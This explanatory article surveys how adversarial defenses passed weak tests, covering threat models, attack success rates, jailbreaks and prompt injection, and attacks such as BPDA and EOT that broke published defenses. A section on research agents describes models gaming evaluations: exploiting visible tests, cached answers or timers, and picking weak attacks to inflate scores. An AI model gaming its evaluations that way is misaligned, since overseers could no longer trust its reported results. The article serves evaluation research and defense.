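# Weak attacks in AI safety research: how defenses passed easy tests, and how a reward could demand hard ones

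## Why a defense's score depends on the attack

Machine-learning models can fail badly on inputs built to make them fail, and a good part of AI safety and security research goes into preventing this. Researchers usually develop a defense, which is a change to a model or the system around it that is meant to stop a stated kind of attack. It may be extra training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a more carefully worded instruction. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how many attacks succeed. For an image classifier, they report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within agreed limits. For a language model, they more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted cases in which the attack reaches its goal.

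Either number measures how one defense performs against one attack, rather than the defense alone, and the people who built the defense usually chose the attack too.

### The attacks and their rules

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to make a machine-learning system err. In the standard illustration, which Zhang (2026) repeats in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, somebody alters a picture of a cat so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier labels it a dog.

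Language models made other kinds of attack possible. In a jailbreak, a user gives the model an input that makes it do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider targets the user by hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *The Attacker Moves Second* by whether the attack defeats the developer's intentions or the user's.

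Unlearning is a defense that uses further training to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, from a model. An attacker tries to bring the knowledge back, often by training the model a little more.

Whether an attack broke a defense depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. A threat model specifies this by fixing the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the capability is usually limited by a distance: if x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Under a common choice of D, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and gradients (the derivatives that show which small change to the input would do most harm), to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. Carlini and colleagues adopt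 Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep secret only something like a key, which is easy to replace if it leaks. The threat model also limits what the defender claims. If a team promised robustness up to some ε, an attack that needs twice that distance is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

Attacks within the same threat model differ enormously in strength. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs, or a fixed procedure, that a tester picks without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense it faces. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, even when the attacks are the best in the literature, because those attacks were tuned on other defenses.

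### The central inequality

Take one threat model and let A be the set of all attacks it permits. For test case i, write s<sub>i</sub>(a) = 1 if attack a succeeds and 0 if it fails. The measured ASR of attack a is the average of s<sub>i</sub>(a) over the n cases. But a real attacker has no loyalty to a, and may use whatever works on each case, so the worst-case rate, ASR\*, is

$$\mathrm{ASR}^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a'\in A}s_i(a')\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a)=\mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

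This follows because the maximum over a set is never smaller than any of its members. For classifiers the bound is reversed, since successful attacks lower accuracy, so true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy measured under any one attack. A successful attack therefore shows that the defense can be broken, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different one would succeed.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as L − L̂. L is the model's expected loss when the worst permitted input replaces each original one, and L̂ is its loss under the particular attack a tester ran. Ordinary test error can fall above or below the true value, but L̂ can only err by being too low, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The difference can be large enough to reverse the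 ranking of two defenses. On one set of small images, the defense PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the attacks first used on it, and a model trained on adversarial examples kept 47%. Stronger attacks by Uesato and colleagues took PixelDefend below 10% but did not lower the other model's accuracy by a comparable amount.

In a made-up example, a team tests one unchanged defense on 1,000 cases. Attack A breaks 20 of them and attack B breaks 930. The team would report an ASR of 2% if it ran only A and 93% if it ran only B. Both figures are correct. Averaging them gives 47.5%, which describes no attacker. The worst-case ASR on these cases is at least 93%, and how much A adds depends on overlap. If A's 20 cases are all among B's 930, the two attacks together break 930 cases; if none are, they break 950. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask testers to count case by case and to credit the defense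 with a case only when every attack failed on it.

Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-injection defenses that mark up or repeat parts of the model's prompt. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a benchmark's ready-made attacks, but above 95% on both defenses with a search adapted to the defense. These were two of the twelve defenses they broke.

The inequality does carry one condition, which hides in the symbol s<sub>i</sub>(a): a recorded success has to be a real one. With language models a judge, often another language model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and judges err both ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

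$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs still come out at 0.46 and 0.60. The second of these is too high, so it is no lower bound on anything until someone removes the false positives. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

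### More test cases do not cure a weak attack

An attack that fails in all 50 independent trials could still have a true success rate of about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 50 trials is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 6%. More generally, after n independent trials without a success, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and rewordings of one template don't count as separate trials because they aren't independent.

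That is sampling error, and running more tests reduces it. More tests don't reduce the error from a weak attack. Medical researchers face both problems and treat them separately. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on reviewing the harms of treatments, a report of zero adverse events raises two questions: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the study follow, and for how long? The rule of three addresses only the second question. In the made-up case, 20 successes in 1,000 give a confidence interval of very roughly 1% to 3%. Running attack A on 100,000 cases would narrow that interval to very close to 2%, but the 93% would still be far outside it.

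Random testing also cannot replace an attacker who searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who searches for the bad input may find it directly.

The number of tries per case also changes the result, and people often compare figures that measure different things. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. At p = 1% and K = 392, a setting from a published jailbreak study, that is 98%. An earlier study reported an ASR of 0.31 on the model Llama 2 7B Chat for 160 requests with no jailbreak added and one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 tries for each of the same requests, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and measured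 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so the extra tries may not account for all of the difference. The second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) includes the number of tries with its own figure, reporting that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts.

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the attack budget, meaning the queries, computing steps or human hours the attacker could use. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI models that companies offer as an online service, recommends that testers settle the threat model beforehand, let the attacker know everything about the defense, and state how much computing and how many queries the attack used.

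### The parallel with weak baselines

A more familiar version of this problem arises when machine learning papers compare a new method with an older one, the baseline. The same authors run both methods, and if they run the baseline badly, the new method looks good.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common this is in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak baseline. They compared a fast, rough solution with a slow, precise one, or chose an inefficient numerical method for the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran the comparison for ten papers with a stronger baseline, and in seven the baseline did better. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted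 results from 885 papers on learning from networks and found that 67.1% of those analysed gave at least one method a significantly worse result than another paper had already recorded for it. Some of these mismatches may come from differing test protocols, which Ritzert's automatic extraction cannot always tell apart. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, in which the claimed gains came from under-reported scores for the models before that training.

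All of this can happen without dishonesty. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers have total control over their baselines and can handicap one by accident, for example by choosing settings that suit the new method. They also have little reason to look for the mistake. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a study of recommender systems, found that one film-rating benchmark had misleading baselines for years, while the Netflix Prize, a contest on similar data, had good ones. The paper's explanation is that journals and conferences reward novelty, whereas the contest paid people to get better results from known methods.

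Most of this applies to attacks as well as baselines. Researchers who propose a defense choose the attack to test it against, decide whether to tune that attack, and benefit when the attack does poorly. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training) and found that they relied on outdated attacks and weak threat models, much as one would expect from the baseline studies.

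The parallel gives out in three places, and each makes matters worse for defenses.

When a new method has been compared with a weak baseline, correcting the baseline shrinks or reverses the reported gain, but the method still works: a learned solver that loses to a better numerical method still solves equations. When a defense has been tested only against a weak attack, a stronger attack may leave no security to claim. Showing that the defense slows the attacker down is not enough to save the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) considers two equally robust defenses, one that an attacker beats in one second and another that takes ten, and concludes that the extra time does not increase robustness. Not every attacker is determined, however, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that a high attack success rate under adaptive attack need not describe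 the risk from ordinary users. A filter that stops casual misuse may well be worth having, but the paper presenting it should state a threat model limited to casual misuse.

Baseline comparisons also measure average performance, which a tester can estimate from a sample of typical inputs. But a defense's security depends on the worst case, because an attacker needs only one attack that works reliably, however many others fail.

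Researchers can look up a good baseline, at least in principle, and Ritzert found fewer stale results on a group of benchmarks whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard. No such list of attacks can be complete, because a future attack may use an idea that nobody has had yet, so evaluators can't be sure when to stop searching. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that even the exact worst case within a threat model understates the full risk, because the small changes the threat model permits are only part of all the inputs that fool a classifier.

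Zhang thinks the field treats defenses unfairly. An attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while readers take a defense paper to be making a claim about all attacks, and Zhang argues that this drives people away from defense work. The complaint about incentives may be right, but the asymmetry comes from the inequality above, and no change in reviewing habits will remove it. Authors can claim less, by stating a narrow threat model and testing the defense against strong attacks within it.

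### Why research agents raise the stakes

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. Its reward is the score its developers use to train it or to select among its results. Reward hacking means raising that score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Ulurmak and Kurban cite reports by the evaluation group METR that leading models exploited visible test cases, cached answers or the evaluation's timer.

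AI agents already write one kind of defense, software patches, and *CWE-bench* (2026) tests that skill with safeguards against cheating. A patch passes only if one check confirms that the flaw is gone and another confirms that the program still works. The agents can't access the network except to reach their own model, because agents in other tests had fetched published fixes or exploited the grading software. A patch is graded against a known flaw, but a defense against jailbreaks has to be graded against an attack. If the agent also supplies the attack, it controls both the defense and the test that scores it.

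Human authors have always been able to choose the attacks that test their own defenses, but they work slowly and colleagues sometimes check them. Even so, Carlini and colleagues counted in 2019 only about one paper re-testing earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. An agent can produce defenses far faster than people can re-test them. If it tries many pairings of defense and attack and reports the best score, it will tend to select weak attacks even without any intent to deceive. Uesato and colleagues defined obscurity as the gap between true risk, L, and measured risk, L̂. Since L̂ = L − (L − L̂), an agent rewarded for low measured risk gains as much by making its failures hard to find as by removing them.

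## Adversarial-example defenses and the obfuscated-gradients paper, 2014 to 2018

Early attacks on image classifiers were slow, because each adversarial example took a costly optimisation run of its own. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, managed with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

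J is the loss that training reduces. It is high when the network with weights θ fails to give picture x its true label y. The gradient has one entry per pixel. The attacker brightens a pixel by ε if its entry is positive and darkens it by ε if the entry is negative.

Such a small change can fool a network because a picture has so many pixels. If part of the network computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and an illustrative m = 0.05, the shift is about 3.9, though no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the pictures that Goodfellow and colleagues altered at ε = 0.25.

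The step also took little enough computation to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues kept generating new adversarial examples and trained the network to classify them correctly, a method called adversarial training. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they measured both figures with the same one-step attack.

### From one step to many

A single step works well when the loss rises steadily across the whole permitted region. If the slope bends, the step can land somewhere harmless. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the obvious remedy, which is to take many small steps, check the slope again before each one, and clip the picture back whenever it strays more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this attack their standard under the name projected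 gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here L is the loss, α is the step size, S is the set of permitted changes, and Π moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one. The search starts from a random point near the original picture.

A search like this can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when there is a higher one nearby. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that a few isolated points with higher loss might exist.

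The extra steps changed the results considerably. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, their best network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Networks that they trained only on one-step examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of examples that one step produces.

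Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing its defense only with the one-step attack. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so the 70% could only have come from a weak attack.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known defense of these years. It works on a classifier's last layer, the softmax, which turns raw class scores z (called logits) into probabilities:

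$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is a "temperature", normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records the probabilities it gives for the training pictures, and trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then sets T back to 1 to use the second network. Papernot and colleagues expected this to smooth the network, so that small changes to a picture would affect its output less.

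Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation with an attack that uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change at a time. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to the gradients the attack relies on, which had shrunk by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

That explanation was nearly right, but the small gradients had little to do with robustness. Training at T = 100 pushes the network to make its logits about 100 times larger to offset the division by T, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1. If two classes would ordinarily differ by 3 in their logits, the softmax gives the less likely class about 5% of the other's probability. With a difference of 300, it gives about 10<sup>−130</sup> as much, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no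 direction to follow, even if a misclassified image is as close as before.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked this out and divided the logits by T before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time. The comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner admit it isn't quite fair, because they had tuned the attack on the distilled network.

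In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, cutting its success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%. They did not test the modified attack. A second failed attack adds little evidence that a defense works when it depends on the same gradients as the first. That dependence does not fully explain this result, though, because the fast gradient sign method still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits for it too, and they could not say why.

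They then built stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change δ that gives the picture a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where f falls to zero or below once the classifier outputs t, and c balances the two aims. They tried seven versions of f. The best needed about a third of the distortion that the worst did, and the worst was cross-entropy loss, the version that earlier papers had most often suggested. One of the best works directly on the logits, so the saturated softmax can't hide anything from it. The resulting attacks succeeded on 100% of pictures, with or without distillation. Distillation did raise the average distance to an adversarial example somewhat, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

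By 2017 the researchers who proposed defensive distillation agreed that attackers could evade it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) identifies the problem as gradient masking, in which the model lacks useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist, and proposes a revised version of the defense.

### Ten detectors

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers under three threat models. In the first, which is the easiest for the defender, the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. In the second, the attacker knows how the detector was trained but doesn't have its parameters, so he trains a copy on other data and attacks that. Examples that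 fool the copy often fool the original too, which researchers call transfer. In the third and hardest, the attacker also has the detector's parameters.

For most of the tailored attacks, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single objective and searched for a picture that fooled both. The table gives six of the ten results. Each distance is the average distance between the original pictures and their altered versions, so a larger number is better for the defender.

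| Detector | Attacks that ignore the detector | Attack tailored to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | Detects 98.5% | Succeeds on 100%; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate detector network (MNIST) | Detects 98% | Succeeds on 100%; distance rises to 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Detects 99% of simple attacks; 81% of stronger ones, with 28% false alarms | Evades it; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
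| Density of inner-layer values (MNIST) | Detects the attack | Evades it; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout (MNIST) | Detects 96% of simple attacks; 75% of stronger ones | Succeeds on 98%; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blurring the picture (MNIST) | Neutralises 80% | Evades it; distance does not rise |

The dropout detector was the hardest to break. It runs the network 30 times, switching off random neurons each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of attempts using the method that had broken other detectors, and a tester who stopped there might have reported that it resists white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner looked for the reason and found that the detector's score varied too widely in size for their search to balance it against how much the picture changed. They rewrote the objective so that one picture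 had to fool a whole sample of networks with random neurons switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, which was still imperceptible. They called the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

Two other defenses failed for reasons that had little to do with clever attacks. One, a detector, looked for unusual values in the directions along which natural pictures hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the border of a digit picture is almost always exactly black and typical attacks leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, natural and adversarial pictures showed no detectable difference. The other defense simplified its input, which made its network nearly three times harder to attack. But the original network was a weak baseline, and an ordinary convolutional network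 with no defense was harder to attack than the defended one.

Five of the ten defenses added no robustness against tailored attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the defenses to test them, because the researchers who proposed them had not released their code, even when asked.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

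By early 2018 most new defenses had been tested against iterated attacks such as PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many of them passed because they broke the gradients that PGD follows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they call gradients obfuscated when the defense's design necessarily makes them useless to an attacker. Distillation had masked its gradients as a side effect of training, but the newer defenses usually did so through a component that their designers had added deliberately. The paper distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

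Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that can't be differentiated. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that, like a thermometer, fills up as the value rises. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Buckman and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

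Stochastic gradients come from a defense that makes random choices each time it runs. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off neurons in every layer, with probabilities that depend on their values. An attacker who computes the gradient once learns how to fool one random version of the network, but a different version classifies the next picture.

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations before it classifies. PixelDefend, for example, replaces each picture with a nearby one to which a generative model assigns higher probability, and finding that picture takes many successive evaluations of the model. The gradient through such a chain is a product of many factors. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10<sup>−46</sup>, and a thousand factors of 1.1 to about 10<sup>41</sup>. An attack can't use a gradient of either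 size to choose a step.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass turns the picture into an output, and the backward pass works back from the output to find how each pixel affected it. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the paper's remedy for shattered gradients, keeps the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, it replaces the step that lacks a usable gradient with a similar function that has one.

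In a made-up example, a classifier labels an image with one pixel. The defense g rounds the pixel's value to the nearest 0.25, and the classifier computes a score s(u) = u² − 0.37 from the rounded value u. A positive score means a wrong label. The pixel's original value is x = 0.60, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05.

1. Rounding turns 0.60 into 0.50, and the score is 0.25 − 0.37 = −0.12, so the classifier is right.
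2. The true gradient is the slope of s at 0.50, which is 1, times the slope of the rounding at 0.60. That second slope is 0, because 0.59 and 0.61 round to 0.50 as well. The product is 0, and PGD stays at 0.60 however many steps it takes.
3. With BPDA the attacker pretends, on the backward pass only, that rounding changes nothing, so its slope is 1. The product is now 1 × 1 = 1, which tells the attacker to raise the pixel.
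4. A step of 0.02 leads to 0.62. This still rounds to 0.50 and the score is still −0.12, but the estimated gradient is still 1, so the attacker goes on.
5. The next step leads to 0.64, which rounds to 0.75. The score is 0.5625 − 0.37 = 0.1925, and the classifier is wrong. The pixel has moved by 0.04, within the limit.

The example also shows why the forward pass has to keep the real defense. An attacker who ignored the rounding would compute a score of 0.62² − 0.37 = 0.0144 at step 4, count it as a success and stop. The actual system would round 0.62 to 0.50 and classify it correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner saw the same problem at full scale, where replacing the step on both passes did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

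For any defense g that returns roughly the picture it received, the same trick reads

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

This covers compression and noise removal, for example. For thermometer encoding, which does not return a picture, they used a version that replaces each jump with a ramp. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter less over many steps.

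### Averaging over randomness, and searching elsewhere

Random defenses call for a different approach. If the defense applies a random change t to the picture, the attacker wants one altered picture that fools the classifier for most choices of t. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore follows the average gradient, which the attacker estimates from k random draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

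Suppose that for some pixel 60% of draws give a gradient of +1 and 40% give −1. A single draw points the wrong way 40% of the time, but the average of 100 independent draws does so only about 2% of the time.

"Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested its defense with a single step along a single gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 0%. To check whether this depended on lucky random draws, they recounted, crediting the defense with any picture it classified correctly at least once in ten runs, and accuracy was still below 10%.

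For defenses that use long chains of computation, the obfuscated-gradients paper proposes reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable. Suppose a defense g moves every picture onto some set of "natural" pictures before classifying it. The attacker finds a function h that produces only pictures already in that set, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z instead of over pixels. Because g leaves these pictures unchanged, the attacker never needs its gradient.

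Defense-GAN uses a generative network G, which turns random numbers z into digit-like pictures, and classifies the picture G(z) closest to the input. The attackers searched for a z whose picture looked like the original digit but got the wrong label. They always found one, and the distortion needed was only 1.46 times that for an undefended classifier. These pictures should have defeated a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest picture. The real one finds it only approximately, and its errors replaced the attackers' pictures with others that it classified correctly. The attackers used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

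### The nine defenses at ICLR 2018

To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine was a detection method that its authors had not proposed as a defense. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, within the threat models that the original papers had set.

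The middle column gives accuracy under the attacks that each defense's authors had used.

| Defense | Data | Reported by its authors | Left after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Adapted attack never succeeded | 5% |
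| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Tested with single steps only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

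ImageNet is a much harder set of large photographs, so figures from different datasets aren't comparable. Most of the CIFAR-10 rows share a limit, under which no pixel can change by more than 0.031 of its range, or 8 levels out of 256. (The exception is cascade adversarial training, at 0.015.) Among the rows that share this limit, the stronger attacks changed the ranking. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported figure of 79%, compared with 46% for adversarial training alone. Under the stronger attacks, the combination fell to 30%, while adversarial training alone was at 47%. Anyone who had added the encoding because of the published results would have made the classifier less robust.

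The paper that introduced cascade adversarial training reported only 16% accuracy under attack. The new attacks barely lowered that figure, because the original evaluation had already used a strong optimisation attack. In a field that compares published numbers, this careful testing made cascade adversarial training look worse than PixelDefend, which had reported 46%.

### Objections and replies

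Some authors had argued in advance that a stronger attack was out of reach. The paper on random resizing and padding called an attack over many more random patterns than it had tried "computationally impossible". EOT draws fresh samples at each step instead of going through every pattern, and it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The PixelDefend paper likewise dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. In both cases, the authors treated the fact that one way of computing a gradient failed or took too much computation as evidence about every attack.

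Other objections concerned what the original papers had claimed. Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who had proposed the local intrinsic dimensionality method, which looks at how far an input lies from its neighbours inside the network, told Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that they meant it for studying adversarial examples and not as a defense. The three attackers reported this but tested the method anyway, since a reader might well use it as a defense. They built examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, without trying to evade the detector, and 97% of them passed as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. This refutes the idea that the measure is hard to fool, but it doesn't contradict what Ma and colleagues said about its purpose.

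Guo et al., who proposed the input-transformation defense, said it might be stronger if the attacker lacked full information about how it rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. That may be true, but the claim concerns a weaker attacker, and nobody had tested it.

In a conference talk on the paper, Athalye and Carlini (2018) addressed whether their attacks were correct. They said they had first reproduced each original result with the original weak attack, had shown their findings to the defenses' authors, and had published their code. Reproducing the original results matters most, because it rules out the possibility that they had broken a faulty copy of a defense. They also addressed the complaint that obfuscated gradients were just gradient masking, which researchers already knew to be an incomplete defense. They replied that if researchers had known this, seven of nine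 papers at a leading conference would not have relied on it. That is a fair point about the state of the field, but the critics were right about the definition, since the paper itself calls obfuscated gradients a special case of gradient masking.

Another objection in the talk was that the paper had broken the parts of some defenses separately but never the whole. This is partly fair for the input transformations, which the paper broke one at a time, citing earlier work in which combined defenses were usually not much stronger than their best part. The paper did test two other defenses in combination with adversarial training. PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust, and thermometer encoding made one less robust.

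### Why adversarial training held

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack, a search for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst loss. In practice, PGD is used to find adversarial versions of the pictures in each training batch, and the network is then trained on those.

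This procedure adds no rounding step, random choice or long chain of computation, so the attacker's gradients stay usable. The defender needs them too, since training improves the network only on the failures that the inner attack can find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that ordinary gradient attacks on the trained network succeeded some of the time, at about the rate first reported, as one would expect if the original evaluation was honest and strong.

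The inner attack used in adversarial training must be strong. Networks trained on one-step examples had failed against PGD, and adversarially trained thermometer encoding had a similar but less obvious problem. PGD could not be run on rows of ones and zeros, so the thermometer encoding paper introduced a replacement attack and used it for both training and testing. The replacement was weak, so the network was unprepared for BPDA and the paper's own tests did not reveal this.

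Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network far more thoroughly than was usual. They ran white-box attacks with different numbers of steps and restarts, transferred attacks from separately trained networks, and varied the size of the permitted change. They then publicly challenged other people to attack the networks.

Adversarial training survived, but its protection was modest. More than half of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures still fooled the network, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add that the method was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training against limits on the change to each pixel gave only limited protection when an attacker measured the change in another way. There was also no proof that the defense worked, only the fact that the attackers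 of 2018 could not push its accuracy below the reported figure.

### Signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason

Authors could often have spotted the trouble in their own results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five patterns that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack has every advantage, so it has probably got stuck.
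- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Someone with the weights and gradients can do everything that an outsider can, so the extra access should never hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign. Its authors reported 79% accuracy under their white-box attack, but examples transferred from another network took it down to 67%.
- An attack with no limit on distortion falls short of 100% success. If the attacker may replace the whole picture, no classifier can withstand it. Defense-GAN's authors had run an unlimited attack that fooled the strongest version of their defense less than 5% of the time, and the attack on local intrinsic dimensionality that never succeeded had no limit either.
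- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The paper suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the permitted distance.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

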